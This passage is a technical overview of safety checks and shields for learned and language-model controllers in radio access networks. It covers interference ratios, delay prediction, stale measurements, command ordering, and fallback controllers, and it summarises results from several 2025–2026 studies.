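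A checker could avoid the three-device problem by computing the ratios for the whole schedule, which takes only four divisions for four devices. It could also use a stricter graph, in which two devices conflict if either causes more than a third of the interference the other can tolerate. In the example, each device tolerates 1/0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9, so no other device may contribute more than 0.63. With this graph, the checker would never approve an unsafe schedule of up to four devices, but it would reject every pair in the example, even though all the pairs are safe.

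### Predicting delay in network slices

A slice's delay is harder to predict than interference because it depends on how traffic and radio conditions develop after the command. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) trains a model to predict this delay from past data. Every 100 milliseconds, a learned controller proposes how to divide a cell's capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. If the model predicts too long a delay, a safety layer picks the division closest to the proposal that has acceptable predicted delays.

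In simulation, this reduced violations by up to 93.24% compared with the baselines, but did not eliminate them. The typical prediction error was 4.42 milliseconds, while the delay limit for gaming was 10 milliseconds in some tests and 5 in others. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.42 milliseconds, even a predicted delay of zero would not give 99% confidence of staying below 10. The errors may be smaller when delays are short, but the safety layer performed worse with the 5-millisecond limit.

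SafeSlice used more capacity than the unconstrained controller but slightly less than a controller trained with penalties for exceeding the limits. The penalty-trained controller performed well only when conditions resembled those in its training.

*FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Its learned controllers manage three groups of traffic and can raise or lower a group's capacity by 10%, switch its scheduling method, or do both. The shield blocks capacity cuts in states that a service-quality forecast and a risk score mark as risky. The full system also estimates the next-step results of the controller's three highest-ranked actions and may choose a different one.

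| Controller | Prohibited actions in risky states | Recovery within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 6.67% | 65.5% |
| With the shield | 0% | 80.9% |
| Full FAROS system | 0% | 90.6% |
| Fixed rule without learning | 0% | 97.6% |

The shield changed 22.23% of all decisions (33,347 of 150,000). This figure is not comparable with the 6.67%, which covers only risky states in a separate run without the shield.

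The drop to zero only shows that the shield enforced its rule, and Eftekhari and colleagues do not call it formal safety. The higher recovery rate is better evidence of a benefit. However, a fixed rule that never cuts capacity did best. This simulation suits that rule because one group can gain capacity without taking any from the others. In a real cell, a ban on cuts could leave no capacity for a group that needs more.

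*VeriRAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2026) also places a shield between learned proposals and the network. Two programs propose how to split capacity among URLLC, ordinary broadband and AI traffic. The shield gives URLLC at least 25% of capacity, or 40% under stress, and limits how far the split can change at once. If measurements are stale or very unusual, it moves the split towards one that gives URLLC 55%.

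The shield reduced URLLC violations from 1.66% to 0.40%, but throughput fell from 132.75 to 130.32 megabits per second. Because some violations remained, Basaran and Dressler's results contradict their claim that the shield "eliminates" them. The shield can guarantee a minimum share of capacity, but 40% of a weak radio link may still be too little to meet the delay limit.

### When the measurements are out of date

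Even a correct formula gives the wrong answer if its inputs have changed. In the three-device example, a pair passes with a ratio of 0.91. If one device's signal strength halves before it transmits, its ratio falls to 0.5/1.1, or 0.45, and the transmission fails.

A checker can allow for this with a margin. If it assumes each strength could be off by 20%, the worst ratio for the pair is 0.8/(1.2 + 0.1), or 0.62, and the pair still passes. At 40%, the worst ratio is 0.6/(1.4 + 0.1), or 0.4, so the checker blocks a pair that would usually work. Ibrahim and Nordin's simulation includes Rayleigh fading, a standard model in which a signal can fade almost to nothing, so no fixed margin covers every case.

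*WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the measurements behind a language-model agent's planned network changes are still valid. Before a command executes, the system traces each important number back to its source and checks the units, the age and whether other sources agree. A throughput estimate just calculated from a ten-second-old signal reading counts as ten seconds old. The system repairs simple faults, such as a wrong unit. Otherwise it waits, tries the source again or asks a person.

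They tested it on 600 cases with faulty measurements. It applied an action that the benchmark scored as unsafe in 7.8% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, 10.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.2% with Qwen3-8B.

Most of the 7.8% unsafe rate was due to a scoring error. An audit found that 39 of the 47 decisions marked unsafe were correct, and that the scorer had marked them unsafe because of unimportant disagreements between sources. In the four conditions without this error, 8 of 480 decisions were unsafe, compared with 89 for the safest alternative method. The audit does not show how much of the other two models' unsafe rates is also due to scoring error.

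Removing the checks on age and agreement raised the rate with GPT-5.4-mini from 7.8% to 35.5%. But these checks depend on correct timestamps and source labels, so a sensor that puts a new timestamp on an old reading would defeat them.

### Safe commands in an unsafe order

Checking commands one at a time can miss a danger caused by their timing. Suppose a plan moves phones from one cell to another and then switches off the first cell. Both commands are valid, and so is the final state. But the commands may travel through different interfaces, and if the switch-off takes effect first, the phones lose service.

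*VeraRAN* (Hou and Yang, 2026) tested 177 plans from a language model, all made up of commands that had each passed an individual check. Timing could still make 51 of the plans (28.8%) unsafe. These were 50 of the 81 plans with tight deadlines and 1 of the 96 with relaxed deadlines.

VeraRAN explores the possible delays and orders of events before a plan starts. If any is unsafe, it makes a command wait for evidence that an earlier command has taken effect, then checks the whole plan again. In a separate test, it repaired all 144 plans, though Hou and Yang included only types of plan it was designed to repair. About 87% of the pairs of commands could still run in either order.

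The evidence has to show that a command has taken effect, not just that it was accepted. In 30 simulated transfers of capacity between slices, waiting for the first command to be accepted prevented none of the unsafe states. A fixed wait of 60 milliseconds prevented 17, and waiting until the command had taken effect prevented all 30.

The guarantee assumes that the interfaces keep to their declared delays and report events correctly. If the expected evidence never arrives, the next command stays blocked and the plan remains unfinished. Such a check also covers only the interactions in its model, so it would miss implicit conflicts, which nobody can deduce from the settings.

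### The time a check takes, and when nothing is safe

A check delays harmless commands as well as dangerous ones. Six lookups in a conflict graph take almost no time. The full FAROS system takes 1.75 milliseconds on average to choose and check an action, excluding forecasting and communication, which is over a sixth of the example cell's 10-millisecond budget. VeraRAN usually needs less than a third of a second for plans of 20 to 40 commands, but typically 11 to 28 seconds for closely connected plans of 60 to 100. Delays of that length are acceptable for a planned reconfiguration but too long for scheduling. A slow check also means that the measurements it used are older when the command executes.

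Sometimes the checker rejects every available action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a non-blocking shield to prevent this. Under such a shield, every permitted action must lead to a situation where at least one action is permitted, however the environment behaves within the limits of the model. Without this condition, a shield could let the two alarm sensors get into a situation where every schedule breaks a limit.

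Many practical systems lack such a guarantee. SafeSlice's published algorithm picks the closest division that it predicts to be safe, but doesn't specify what to do if it finds none. In a risky state, FAROS switches the scheduling method as a fallback. In a separate simulation of individual packets, this switch had no clear effect on average delay and slightly reduced the amount of data delivered.

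*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes replacing a rejected action with either another verified action chosen at random or an action from a failsafe controller. The failsafe controller works even when no other action is known to be safe, but it needs the same proof that a fallback controller needs in the Simplex architecture.

### Reactive safeguards behind a check

A pre-execution check relies on a prediction, and only later measurements can show whether the prediction was right. A runtime verifier is therefore more useful after a check than on its own. If the checker has certified a schedule, no scheduled device should have a ratio below the threshold, so a single measurement below it shows that the model or its inputs are wrong. In the three-device example, the verifier could then make the cell schedule one device at a time. The verifier takes 150 milliseconds to react,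 so about 15 wrongly certified schedules would execute before this change.

The operator can also use the failure to improve the check. Forbidding trios one at a time, starting with this one, would be slow because 30 devices form 4,060 trios. Computing the ratios for the whole schedule would fix the problem for every trio at once.

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds such feedback into a shield for Open RAN. Fixed rules first correct any action that breaks a resource limit. Whether an action meets throughput or delay limits depends on later radio conditions, so the shield cannot check this with a formula. Instead, it keeps a record of past decisions whose measured results were acceptable, and can replace a doubtful action with one that worked in a similar situation. Those measurements come from actions that have already been executed, and the new situation may differ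 in ways the record does not capture.

The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* describes a common way to combine the two approaches. Engineers train the controller offline or in simulation, then allow only limited changes to its policy in the live network while they monitor the results. The monitor can also count how often the check intervenes. Engineers should retrain a scheduler that needs correction in nine slots out of ten, even if no unsafe schedule has executed.

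Even a perfect check leaves some tasks to the reactive safeguard, such as adding a transmission for a sensor that the controller keeps leaving out. Demand can also exceed capacity without any bad command, and the network must then handle the overload.

Commands from a fallback controller or a rollback can be unsafe too, so they should normally pass through the same check. But the check may itself be faulty, like the audit program that let through the command behind Facebook's outage. If the fault makes it reject every command, a fallback that needs its approval cannot act. The operator therefore needs a small set of emergency commands that engineers have verified separately and that can bypass the check.
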